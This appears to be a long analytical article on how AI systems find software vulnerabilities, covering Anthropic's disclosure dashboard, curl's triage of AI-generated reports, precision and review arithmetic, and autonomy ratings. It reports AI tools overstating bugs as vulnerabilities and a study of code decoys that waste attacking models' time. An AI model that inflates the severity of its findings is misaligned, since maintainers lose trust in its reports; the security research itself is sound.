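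The dashboard's patch count is also uncertain. Anthropic said in May that it sometimes has to use Claude to look for patches because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so the true number could be higher. But a patch that appears after a report isn't necessarily a response to it. Garrity found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them.

The number of public identifiers isn't a reliable count of flaws either. The dashboard's total of 733 combines 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub advisories, and a finding can have both. One flaw in FreeRDP has two CVE numbers, and it shares a GitHub advisory with two other findings.

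### The November correction

When Anthropic updated the dashboard on 2 November, the totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledged reports were lower than a month before. The company explained that many of its reports had described the same bugs as its other reports. It marked these as duplicates and stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn findings. Almost all of the ledger's 1,654 duplicates date from this period, since the August version had only two entries with a similar label.

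Other totals fell, but the number of reports sent after the firms' review did not, which suggests that most of the duplicates had gone directly to maintainers. The number of direct reports fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225, a drop about equal to the number of duplicates. If nearly all the duplicates were direct reports, about one in three direct reports had repeated another report from Anthropic.

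These duplicates should have been especially easy to catch before submission, because Anthropic had both copies of each finding.

In the ledger, "duplicate" means only a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings, and flaws that were already known are marked as withdrawn. The 1,654 duplicates are therefore evidence of poor checking before submission, not slow reporting. Garrity's November post for VulnCheck attributed them to delay, arguing that the longer Anthropic waits to report a flaw, the more likely somebody else is to find it first. That does happen, and the 18 flaws patched before Anthropic reported them may be examples.

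Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a correction that lowered its totals. The correction also means that totals from before and after it aren't directly comparable. For example, the count rose from 1,596 reports in May to 5,087 in November, but the May figure may include duplicates that Anthropic hadn't yet noticed.

### Schneier's objection and the overdue reports

Security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, some dangerous, but that almost none had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and said it was a big problem that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

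Anthropic had already explained the small number of patches by saying that most reports were still within the 90-day window, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. It added that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the flaws that were taking longer.

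The first reason was fair in May but no longer held by November, when maintainers had had all 1,596 of the May reports for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, only 39% would be patched, or somewhat more after removing duplicates from the 1,596. Even if overloaded maintainers are the only reason for the low number of patches, it leaves the firms' judgement as the main evidence for many of the findings, and most of the direct reports don't have even that.

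Schneier's complaint about missing details also became stronger with time. Keeping a flaw secret while people are still exposed to it is normal, and the ledger will eventually let outsiders check some of what Anthropic held back if the company publishes the details on schedule. In June, Garrity counted ten unrevealed findings that had passed the 90-day deadline. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue high- and critical-severity reports. It gave the maintainers another 30 days but didn't say how many reports were overdue.

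The shorter deadlines Anthropic announced that day don't apply to AI findings that nobody has reviewed. As Zorz noted, the company didn't say which deadline applies to those, so outsiders have no stated date by which to expect the details.

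## What recipients find in reviewed and unreviewed reports

If nobody on the finder's side checks a report, the recipient has to do all the triage. Six people share that work at curl, a data-transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg has led since the 1990s. Stenberg (2026), in *curl 8.23.0*, described them as unpaid members of a team that assesses security reports and also makes the project's decisions. His posts record what the team decided about its reports, so they give an unusually detailed view of the recipient's side.

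### Better reports, and far more of them

In 2025, when curl was still paying bounties, about 5% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities, according to Lbath and colleagues. Stenberg ended the payments in late January 2026 and moved security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. He soon called the move to GitHub a mistake, and curl has taken reports on HackerOne again since 1 March, still without paying for them.

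Stenberg put the confirmed share at roughly 15 to 16% that spring. The team therefore had to read six or seven reports for each real flaw, instead of about twenty, but the number of reports had also risen sharply. In May, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted Stenberg as saying that the project had never been under such pressure. Stenberg was working more than ever, although every vulnerability found in the past few years, except one from 2023, had been of low or medium severity.

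The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg wrote that within days they felt relieved and had time for features and for parts of the code they had neglected. No paying customer complained, but he said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In *"ignore the slop"*, a post from October, Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate. He still had two complaints. The reports were far too long, and AI tools were bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. (He added that human reporters are bad at this too.)

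### Models, users or money

Three things could explain the improvement: better AI models, more capable people using them, or the end of payments.

Anthropic credits the models, and reports that on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. However, the benchmark measures recall, so it doesn't show what share of the flaws a model reports are real. Stenberg's posts contain more direct evidence. Working proofs of concept used to be a hard part of a reporter's job, and he says they now take "just a prompt or two". A reporter who runs the proof can catch many mistakes before sending the report.

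Growing expertise among users is a less likely explanation. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and teams credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Some of these newcomers may be experienced engineers, but such a sudden increase suggests the tools improved more than the users' skills.

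The effect of ending payments is harder to assess. A bounty gives people a reason to submit AI output they don't understand, since they lose little if a report is wrong and get paid if it happens to be right. Removing the money should drive those people away. In March, Stenberg noted in his weekly email that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since the message went out, which fits that explanation. But ending the bounty clearly didn't reduce the number of reports for long. By 24 April, Stenberg was describing an "avalanche" in his weekly email, and as far as he knew, nobody had used Mythos on curl yet.

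Because curl stopped paying for reports just as the models were improving, its record doesn't show how much each change contributed. Better models are probably the main reason so many more real flaws turned up, while the end of payments may have done more to get rid of the worst reports.

### Sorting before sending, and after

AI tools could produce useful reports for curl even in 2025, if a skilled person sorted the results. That autumn, security researcher Joshua Rogers ran several AI code scanners on curl, sifted their findings and sent Stenberg a long list of possible problems. Most were small but real mistakes, and curl merged about 50 fixes as a result. Curl was still paying bounties then, so neither the bounties nor the weaker models of 2025 made bad reports inevitable.

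The curl maintainers did more of the sorting themselves for the 2026 Mythos scan, which reported five vulnerabilities. They judged that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives.

The results differ partly because the finders claimed different things. Rogers sent a list of possible problems, so an ordinary bug counted as a success, whereas the Mythos report listed its findings as vulnerabilities, so an ordinary bug counted as an error. Rogers and others had also helped remove many of the easier bugs before Mythos was run. And with only five findings, a different decision on one of them would change the result from 20% to 40% or zero.

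Over about a year, work on curl by engineers at Aisle, a security company with its own AI tools, led to 35 CVE numbers, more than any other group or person has contributed. The engineers also wrote dozens of changes to curl's code. Stenberg attributes this to detailed and accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". He doesn't say how many reports Aisle sent in total, so the share that were valid is unknown. It is also unclear how many candidates its engineers rejected before reporting.

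### Forty-five unreviewed reports

In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for maintainers willing to receive unreviewed reports. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an automated email arrived on 5 November with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The email also contained 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which the team hadn't yet analysed when he wrote.

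This was the team's verdict on the 45:

| curl's decision | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report recommended that curl replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

Of these 45 unreviewed reports, 41 (91%) described real bugs, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Among the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year, about 43% described ordinary bugs, and more than 11% were confirmed as vulnerabilities.

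Two things make the 11% look worse than it might have. First, curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some problems it would once have accepted now count as ordinary bugs. Stenberg's reason is that AI tools try strange combinations of options that no real program would use. Second, the batch didn't include the scanner's best find. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of somebody uploading a file to it. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and released its next version two weeks early. It was the first flaw the project had rated high-severity since 2023. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg called it "awesome". How much of the report Tong wrote or checked isn't public.

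VulnCheck argued that OSS Scanner shifts validation work to maintainers and that curl's rejections cast doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate. The first point is right. Stenberg had to file the 45 reports one by one, with some scripting and a lot of manual work. He spread them over several days to spare the team, and the maintainers "worked fiercely" to assess each one. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often someone had to study an overlong report and write the fix.

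The second point is weaker. Anthropic's 94.2% also includes real bugs outside a project's threat model, and many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs might qualify. If so, the firms' 94% and curl's 91% are similar. Curl's result does show that a maintainer can learn little from this kind of true-positive rate about how many vulnerabilities to expect.

Stenberg wrote that curl had joined willingly because the reports help improve the software, but that the project might reconsider if the findings stayed so trivial.

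### Why wolfSSL confirmed 97%

Lbath and colleagues contrast curl's 5% with the 97% of reports confirmed by wolfSSL, an encryption library. Most of the gap may have little to do with either project, because the two figures measure very different things.

curl's 5% covers everything that anybody sent in during 2025, including reports from people hoping for a bounty. The 97% comes from a wolfSSL post about Anthropic's open-source work in October 2026, so it probably covers only reports from Claude. curl's closest equivalent is the OSS Scanner batch. If wolfSSL counts every real bug as confirmed, the comparison is between 97% and 91%. If it counts only vulnerabilities, it is between 97% and 11%, and there is a large difference to explain.

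Review before submission may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* is the public record of one flaw, a memory error in how the wolfSSL library copies data from a certificate. According to the record, the security firm Calif triaged the finding, judged it a true positive of medium severity and handled the disclosure. A firm that did this for every report would have removed most false alarms before they reached wolfSSL, but not necessarily ordinary bugs.

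How easily recipients can tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug also depends on the kind of software. Anthropic lists CVE numbers for 12 separate findings in wolfSSL, an encryption library. Five are memory errors, and seven are failures in the cryptography itself, such as accepting a forged certificate or signature. Few people would call those seven ordinary bugs, because the purpose of an encryption library is to prevent such failures. curl moves data for other programs, which can combine its many options as they like, so its team more often has to decide whether a strange result is a flaw in curl or a mistake by the program using it.

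wolfSSL also reported in *How Claude Mythos Preview helped harden wolfSSL* that an early Mythos scan led to eight CVE numbers. The company was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models, but none of those models had found the flaws. wolfSSL employs Stenberg to work on curl full-time, so wolfSSL and curl are not rivals with opposite views of AI.

One could test the effect of review by having the same firm check a random half of a project's candidates and sending the other half to recipients unchecked. Nobody has published such a trial for either project.

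### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix, and the table gives seven of their results. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are older services that run conventional fuzzers, OSS-Fuzz on many open-source projects and syzbot on the Linux kernel. Project Zero's figures cover flaws reported from 2019 to 2021. The column on checking draws on the programmes' own descriptions.

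| Programme | Who checked the findings before sending | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | A human expert, at least in 2025 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero | Its own researchers | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Patch the Planet | Trail of Bits engineers | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, through the firms | Outside security firms | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, direct | No independent check | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
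| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Software | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Software | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |

(The survey's split between Anthropic's two routes differs by nine reports from the one on Anthropic's dashboard. The total is the same.)

The fivefold difference in fix rates between Anthropic's two rows can't be attributed to review alone, because fix rates also vary widely among programmes that check their reports in similar ways. People reviewed the reports from both Big Sleep and Patch the Planet, yet recipients fixed 94% of Big Sleep's and 24% of Patch the Planet's. Software alone checked the findings from OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, and recipients fixed 71% and 26% of them, respectively. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the way a report is sent can't by itself explain the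 differences in fix rates.

Comparing Anthropic's two routes removes some of these problems, since the same company's models produced both groups of reports. False positives alone probably don't explain the gap in fix rates. If maintainers fixed real problems equally often on both routes, about 80% of the direct reports would have to be false. At curl, only four of 45 unreviewed reports described no real problem, although one project can't represent hundreds.

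Nor is there an obvious difference in age. On the dashboard's figures, at least 65% of the direct reports and 75% of the reviewed ones were sent after 22 May, so the reviewed group seems to be no older. (That doesn't show how many of either group were sent in the last few weeks before the count.)

Severity is a more plausible explanation, because the direct reports were less serious on average, at least in May, and a maintainer with little time will sensibly fix the serious ones first. The two groups of reports may also have gone to different projects, some of which may have nobody available to write a fix.

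curl's own record shows how much the recipient matters. Of the 41 real problems in the November batch, 11 were still open on 18 November, so the team had dealt with about 30 in under two weeks. That is two-thirds of a batch that nobody had reviewed, compared with 5% for Anthropic's direct reports overall. curl had asked for the reports and has a team that responds quickly. wolfSSL, which gives its average time from report to fix as 36 hours, would probably also do well whichever route a report took.

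A ready-made patch may help as well. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches Patch the Planet submitted, although they had fixed only 24% of the issues it reported. But engineers may have chosen to write patches for the issues maintainers cared about most, in which case maintainers would have fixed many of them anyway.

### What recipients now demand

Some recipients now ask more of finders before they will look at a report. In 2026, Google's bounty programme for open-source software and GitHub's bounty programme both began requiring a proof of concept, and GitHub adopted a stricter definition of a valid report. Lbath and colleagues found no measured effect from requiring a proof of concept and rated the evidence for this requirement as weak.

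Requiring a proof will probably have only a modest effect. When proofs were difficult to write, the requirement kept out people who didn't understand their own finding. Now that a model can write them, it may keep out only the laziest reporters. The findings in curl's November batch came with inputs that reproduced the problem, but the team still judged that 40 of the 45 weren't vulnerabilities. A proof can show that a bug exists, but the team and Claude mostly disagreed about whether the bugs mattered.

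curl has changed where people send reports instead. Under the policy in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, finders have had to file flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub since 26 October. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Stenberg explained that over 90% of submissions in recent years could quickly be judged less than high, and that the team needed outside help to survive the flood. He accepted that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

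He also considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but the CVE Program has an appeals process, so somebody else could assign a number to a real vulnerability if curl refused to.

Under the new policy, if somebody reports a minor curl flaw on HackerOne, the team asks them to refile it on GitHub and closes the original as "informative", even if the flaw is real. Counting curl's informative reports as failures therefore understates how often the finders were right.

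In return, outsiders can check curl's decisions. Each public report is first labeled as under assessment, and later labeled with a severity or as not a vulnerability. Anyone can comment, and the team will reconsider if someone makes a convincing case. A finder who thinks curl wrongly dismissed a flaw can dispute the decision publicly, which is rarely possible when a finder's own reviewers discard a candidate.

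The Linux kernel's developers ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Their rule makes sense if other people with similar tools are likely to find the same bug soon. This happened in the autumn of 2026, when three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the agreed publication date.

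Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders send only reports they have confirmed, include a proposed fix with each, and publish how many targets and reports their results come from. They present this as their own deduction, and it hasn't been tested against the public records. The recommendation would move most of the triage back to the finder, while curl's policy spreads it among volunteers. Neither approach reduces the total amount of human checking unless more of it is automated, as Elastic and others are trying to do.

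## What the rejected findings reveal

Recipients such as curl's maintainers can judge only the reports they receive. If people on the finder's side threw out other candidates first, the recipients' verdicts depend on those people's skill as well as on the AI system. An outsider who knew how many candidates were thrown out could separate the two contributions, at least roughly. Finders rarely publish that number, but an outsider can still calculate limits on how accurate the system was.

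### How review raises precision

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidates, and 200 of them are real flaws. Reviewers keep 190 of the real ones (95%) and reject 90% of the 800 false ones, so they also keep 80 false ones. They send 270 reports, of which 70% are real, and discard the other 730 candidates, or 73% of the total.

The same calculation works for any campaign in which people review every candidate. Let *p* be the precision before review, *s* the share of real findings that the reviewers keep, and *r* the share of false ones that they reject. Real findings that get through make up *ps* of all candidates, and false ones that get through make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Therefore:

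precision after review = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

In the example, that is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or 70%. Very different systems can end up with the same public record:

| Precision before review | Real findings kept | False findings rejected | Discard share | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No review | No review | None | 70% |
| 20% | 95% | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 71% |

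The last system is wrong 19 times out of 20, but its reviewers reject so many of the wrong findings that recipients would rate it slightly above the first.

A company's record depends much more on how many false findings its reviewers catch than on how many real ones they keep. If the reviewers in the second row caught 80% of the false findings instead of 90%, precision after review would fall to 54%. If they instead kept 75% of the real ones rather than 95%, it would fall only to 65%, despite their rejecting 50 real flaws instead of 10. A company that cares about its record therefore has a reason to reject anything doubtful, and nobody outside would know about the real flaws it rejected.

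If a company published the share of candidates its reviewers discarded, outsiders could estimate what share of all the AI's candidates were real vulnerabilities. In the second row, reviewers sent 27% of the candidates, and 70% of those were real, so at least 19% of all candidates were real. The true share is a little higher because the reviewers also rejected some real ones.

### How accurate XBOW's system could have been

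XBOW has not published the number of findings its staff rejected before submission, called *d* here. Of the 886 reports that programmes had ruled on, 641 were resolved, triaged or duplicates. If every rejected finding was false, the system's precision before review was 641 / (886 + *d*).

| Findings that staff rejected | Precision before review |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 500 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 22% |

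If staff rejected more than 396 false findings, most of the system's findings were wrong. That would matter for the rating scale of Lbath and colleagues, who call a system "capable" when most of its delivered results hold up. They also treat the share of results that hold up as a good proxy for how much human review the results still need. The proxy fails if people have already done much of the review before anyone measures that share.

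The available evidence doesn't settle which row is right. Staff could have found the time to reject 2,000 findings, since at the 18 minutes per finding that Doyensec measured, the work would have taken one person 600 hours, or fifteen weeks. But a validator had already passed each finding, so staff would have had to reject about two-thirds of what the validators passed. That rate seems high for validators that run the attack. It is more plausible for validators that use a language model, which XBOW wrote that its validators sometimes did, although Dolan-Gavitt described purely mechanical ones.

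The table may also understate the AI's precision. Staff may have rejected real flaws they couldn't confirm, or working attacks on systems that a programme excluded. If half of 500 rejected findings were real, precision before review would be 64%, not 46%.

### Anthropic's range, and how to narrow it

By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities and rejected 367. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if all 31,590 unreviewed candidates are false, to 99%, if they are all real.

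curl's experience suggests that the true figure is closer to the top of the range, since 41 of the 45 unreviewed reports it received described real bugs. But that was one project, and the reports arrived after Anthropic's count. The unreviewed candidates may also include weaker ideas than the ones Anthropic sends out, because Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct "crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced.

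A small random sample would remove most of this uncertainty. Suppose the firms randomly picked 300 of the unreviewed candidates and found that 180 of them, or 60%, were real. The usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or about 5.5 percentage points. For a sample of this size, the margin is at most 5.7 points, whatever share is real. Including the candidates already reviewed would put the real share of all 37,966 at about 66%, and probably between 61% and 70%. The range would shrink from 83 points to about nine.

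The firms could check 300 candidates in nine days at their summer pace or fifteen days at their autumn pace. If the backlog were ten times as large, they would need to check hardly any more candidates for the same margin of error, because the margin depends almost entirely on sample size. They would have to check four times as many to halve it.

Researchers already do this with conventional scanners. For *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026), reviewers checked 360 findings picked at random from those left after automatic filtering and judged 22.2% to be false positives, with a 95% range of 17.6% to 27.6%.

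The 6,376 candidates that the firms have reviewed are a much larger sample, but Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. Suppose the AI system rates 200 of 1,000 candidates as serious, and 180 of those are real, compared with 320 of the other 800. Reviewing only the 200 serious candidates would give a precision of 90%, but the precision for all 1,000 is 50%. Reviewing more candidates in order of severity would correct the error only slowly, and a margin of error calculated from the first 200 would make the wrong figure look reliable.

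The bias could also run in the opposite direction if a system exaggerates the importance of its weakest ideas. In Anthropic's May figures, severity seems to have made little difference. Subtracting the serious findings from the total leaves about 148 reviewed candidates that Claude had rated medium or low. Reviewers confirmed about 139 of these (94%), compared with 90.6% of the serious ones. The subtraction is approximate because the two counts may not cover exactly the same reviews, and the 148 were not a random sample.

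Random selection wouldn't correct the firms' mistakes or their loose definition of a real flaw.

### A published denominator from 2025

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, by security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), is one of the clearest early records of an AI system's failures. Heelan tested whether o3, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, could find a flaw he had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

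He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code that contained the flaw, along with a description of ksmbd and its threat model. He told it which kind of flaw to look for, and to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. The model had no tools and couldn't run the code. Heelan repeated the experiment 100 times:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 |
| Reported no bug | 66 |
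| Reported a false positive | 28 |

(The published numbers add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain why.) Eight of the 36 reports, about 22%, were correct, but all eight described the same flaw. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But among the other reports he noticed a similar flaw he hadn't known about, later assigned CVE-2025-37899. He estimated the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

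o3 found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel without any tools, but Heelan had chosen the code and the type of flaw to look for, and he had to recognise the one useful report among dozens of bad ones.

His numbers also show that making up for a low success rate by repetition takes many runs and produces false alarms. If each run has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, 28 independent runs give a 90% chance of finding it at least once and produce about eight false alarms. At 1% per run, reaching 90% takes about 230 runs.

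False alarms can also make reviewers worse at their job, so in the formula a low *p* can lower *s*. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw explained why Heelan's proposed fix wouldn't work. Heelan noticed this only when he went back through the results, and he doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to catch it, given how many were wrong.

Other tests from that year had similar results. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, researchers at the code-scanning company Semgrep reviewed more than 400 findings in 11 Python web applications. Only 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. Claude Code did best on flaws that let users open somebody else's records by changing an identifier, where 13 of its 59 findings were real, compared with 2 of 38 for database injection.

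### What lies behind 94.5% in 2026

Published rates are now much higher. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic candidates they reviewed, and the best test result in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) was 94.5%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software, twice each, on about 150 source files from a gateway that passes requests to AI models. The gateway's flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorised reports of them. Each model looked for flaws, then reviewed its own findings in a separate session. Precision, calculated only from the findings the model kept, ranged from 65.5% to 94.5%.

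These figures therefore describe precision after the model's own filtering, whereas Heelan's 22% describes raw output. The 2026 models also had tools and could succeed by finding any of hundreds of problems instead of one. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but the gap between 22% and 94.5% doesn't measure how much.

Unusually, Galea Curmi and Wilde also checked reports that the models had explicitly rejected. They examined 1,232 of these, from 12 of the 24 combinations, and found that 680 were real, 541 were false and 11 remained uncertain, so most of the rejections were wrong. Many rejected reports repeated a problem that the model had kept elsewhere, and once repeats were merged, the models had lost about 10% of the real problems they had found.

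Two models with almost the same precision got there in very different ways:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on security flaws, after the model's own filter | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Confirmed security flaws per run | 50 | 95 |
| Reports not kept, over two runs | 100 | 9 |
| Of those, real | 66 | 6 |
| Share of distinct real problems kept | 77% | 98% |

(The last three rows include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.)

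The DeepSeek model had the best precision of all 24 combinations, but it rejected nearly a quarter of the real problems it found. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected almost nothing and found nearly twice as many security flaws per run.

DeepSeek's high precision also came with low coverage. All the combinations together found 265 distinct security flaws. In two runs, DeepSeek found 64 of them, or 24%. GLM-5.3, whose precision was only 85%, found 160, or 60%. Somebody who can check findings with little effort might well prefer GLM-5.3.

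Other software made most of the decisions about which findings were real. A model from a different family read the code, and every new finding then had to pass an isolated test with a working proof. These checks are stricter than a second model's opinion alone, but they don't replace a maintainer's judgment. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that maintainers may accept some of these risks or already block the attacks in ways that don't appear in the code.

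### The cost of a confirmed finding

In the same test, the models cost between $0.01 and $2.90 per confirmed security flaw. Those amounts include the search and the model's own review, but not the independent review, duplicate matching or tests with working proofs.

Buyers pay far more for a finished product. Doyensec bought two $4,000 tests each from XBOW and Aikido, which works out at about $258 for each real XBOW finding and $163 for each real Aikido finding. (These are prices, which include profit and whatever human work the companies do, and several of XBOW's findings had the same cause.)

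Checking can easily cost more than searching. If each check costs *c* and a share *p* of the candidates are real, confirming each real finding costs *c* / *p*, provided the reviewer doesn't miss any. Elastic's automated triage costs about $2 per report. A human check that takes 18 minutes, Doyensec's figure, costs $30 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour.

| Precision before review | Checking cost per real finding, by software at $2 | Checking cost per real finding, by a person at $30 |
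|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2 | $32 |
| 20% | $10 | $150 |
| 1% | $200 | $3,000 |

Software that makes mistakes will cost more than this in practice, since somebody has to deal with its errors.

Checking possible flaws takes AI systems a lot of time too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 runs in which an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws. A second agent labelled each step of the first agent's work. Forming ideas about possible flaws took 7.3% of the running time and checking them took 73.8%. The figure for checking is an upper limit because it includes ambiguous steps. On average, checking an idea took 11.1 times as long as forming it.

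The agent came up with 9,551 ideas, started checking 7,301 of them and abandoned 4,576 of those checks before reaching a conclusion. Those 4,576 ideas can't count as false positives when calculating the share discarded, because the agent didn't show that they were wrong.

### Is a high discard share a bad sign?

A high discard share means that the campaign depended on people who could tell real flaws from false ones. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* argues that such expertise is what limits progress. The security consultancy finds AI useful for leads, but says that almost all of its output still needs an expert to judge whether an attacker can reach the flaw and what harm it could do. SRLabs therefore starts its audits by hand and brings in AI late, so that its staff understand the software before they have to sort a machine's findings. (SRLabs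 sells audits, so it has an interest in the value of experts, but curl's team came to a similar view of AI severity judgements.)

Heelan wrote in reply to a comment on his post that it doesn't matter if a model produces 99% nonsense, as long as something can filter it out. GitHub's security researchers have built a system that works this way. According to AI Productivity, it suggested 1,003 possible issues in more than 40 projects. The model then reviewed each suggestion afresh in a second stage, which cut the list to 139. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes staff manually verifying results before sending reports.

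The model filtered out 864 of its own suggestions, or 86%, which took no staff time. Rejecting them at 18 minutes each would have taken the staff about 260 hours.

Even when people do the checking, a system with a higher share of discarded findings may be the better choice. Suppose one system produces 100 candidates, 60 of them real, and another produces 1,000, 200 of them real. The second is wrong 80% of the time, but it finds 140 more flaws. At $30 per check, the 900 extra checks cost $27,000, or about $193 for each additional flaw. That would be well worth paying for serious flaws in an operating system, but not for the minor bugs that made up most of curl's batch.

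A low discard share doesn't always mean the system is accurate, because reviewers who approve everything discard nothing. The number is most useful alongside the recipients' decisions. If reviewers discard few findings and recipients then reject few, the system is probably accurate.

A high share of discarded findings is strong evidence against a claim that a system works without experts, but only weak evidence that the system isn't worth using. How much that share matters depends on what the checks cost and whether enough people can do them. Anthropic's backlog of 31,590 candidates shows that a shortage of reviewers can matter even to a company that can easily afford the checks.

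### Attackers have different costs

An attacker can skip much of this work. They don't have to write a clear report, agree on a severity rating or persuade a maintainer. A flaw that someone has already reported is as useful to them as a new one until somebody fixes it. They can ignore a programme's exclusions, and also its threat model if the attack gets them something worth having. Above all, they can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. So a system could still be dangerous even if its reports would exhaust a maintainer.

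A maintainer can fix a memory error after seeing a single crash, but an attacker usually has to turn the crash into control of the machine. Antiproof's 180 crashes and three demonstrated attacks on a modified FreeBSD suggest how large the gap between a crash and a working attack can be.

Failed attacks on a live system also risk detection. Suppose each failure carries a 2% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. If 20% of the candidate vulnerabilities are real, an attacker who keeps trying them has a 93% chance of getting in before that happens (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02)). If only 1% are real, the chance falls to 34%. Low precision therefore partly protects a company's own servers. It protects open-source software much less, because attackers can test candidates on a private copy as often as they like before attacking a real target.

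Zhang and colleagues tested whether defenders could waste attackers' time by planting decoys in source code. Each decoy looks like a path from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation, but sits behind a condition that no input can meet. In one version, the input would have to be a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a huge number. The defender knows the huge number's two prime factors and can use them to prove that no such input exists. Nobody knows a practical way to prove it without the factors.

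The team put five decoys into each of 70 test programs and gave five models the same time limit with and without them. With the decoys, the models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real vulnerabilities, and the ones that spent the most effort on decoys lost the most. One model, warned in both conditions that there might be decoys, still found 37.2% fewer when they were present. The team ran each test only once and left out Claude and GPT models, which refused the task, so the size of the effect on the strongest models is unknown.

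## How to classify and word the result

XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's findings before any HackerOne programme saw them. People disagree about whether this review makes the result less autonomous. Anyone describing such a campaign has to settle that question first, because the answer determines what words like "autonomous" can cover.

### Levels of autonomy, correctness and evidence

In November 2026 Lbath and colleagues published a rating scale modelled on the levels of driving automation, which are defined by what the human driver still has to do. The last column applies the scale to the image library from the earlier example.

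| Level | What the system can do | In the image-library example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | An engineer finds the flaw unaided |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action | The system suggests looking at how the library handles widths |
| A2 | Carry out steps that a person specifies | An engineer names the function and asks for a test file |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the system gets stuck | An engineer builds the library and rescues a failed test |
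| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without human intervention | An engineer supplies the library and gets back a flaw with a working proof |
| A5 | Choose its own targets, work across many of them for long periods and recover from its own failures | The system decides to search the library |

Lbath and colleagues give separate ratings for finding flaws, validating them, writing patches and checking patches. They don't rate disclosure, because there is no comparable way to tell whether it was done correctly. An A4 rating therefore doesn't show who wrote the reports or dealt with the maintainers.

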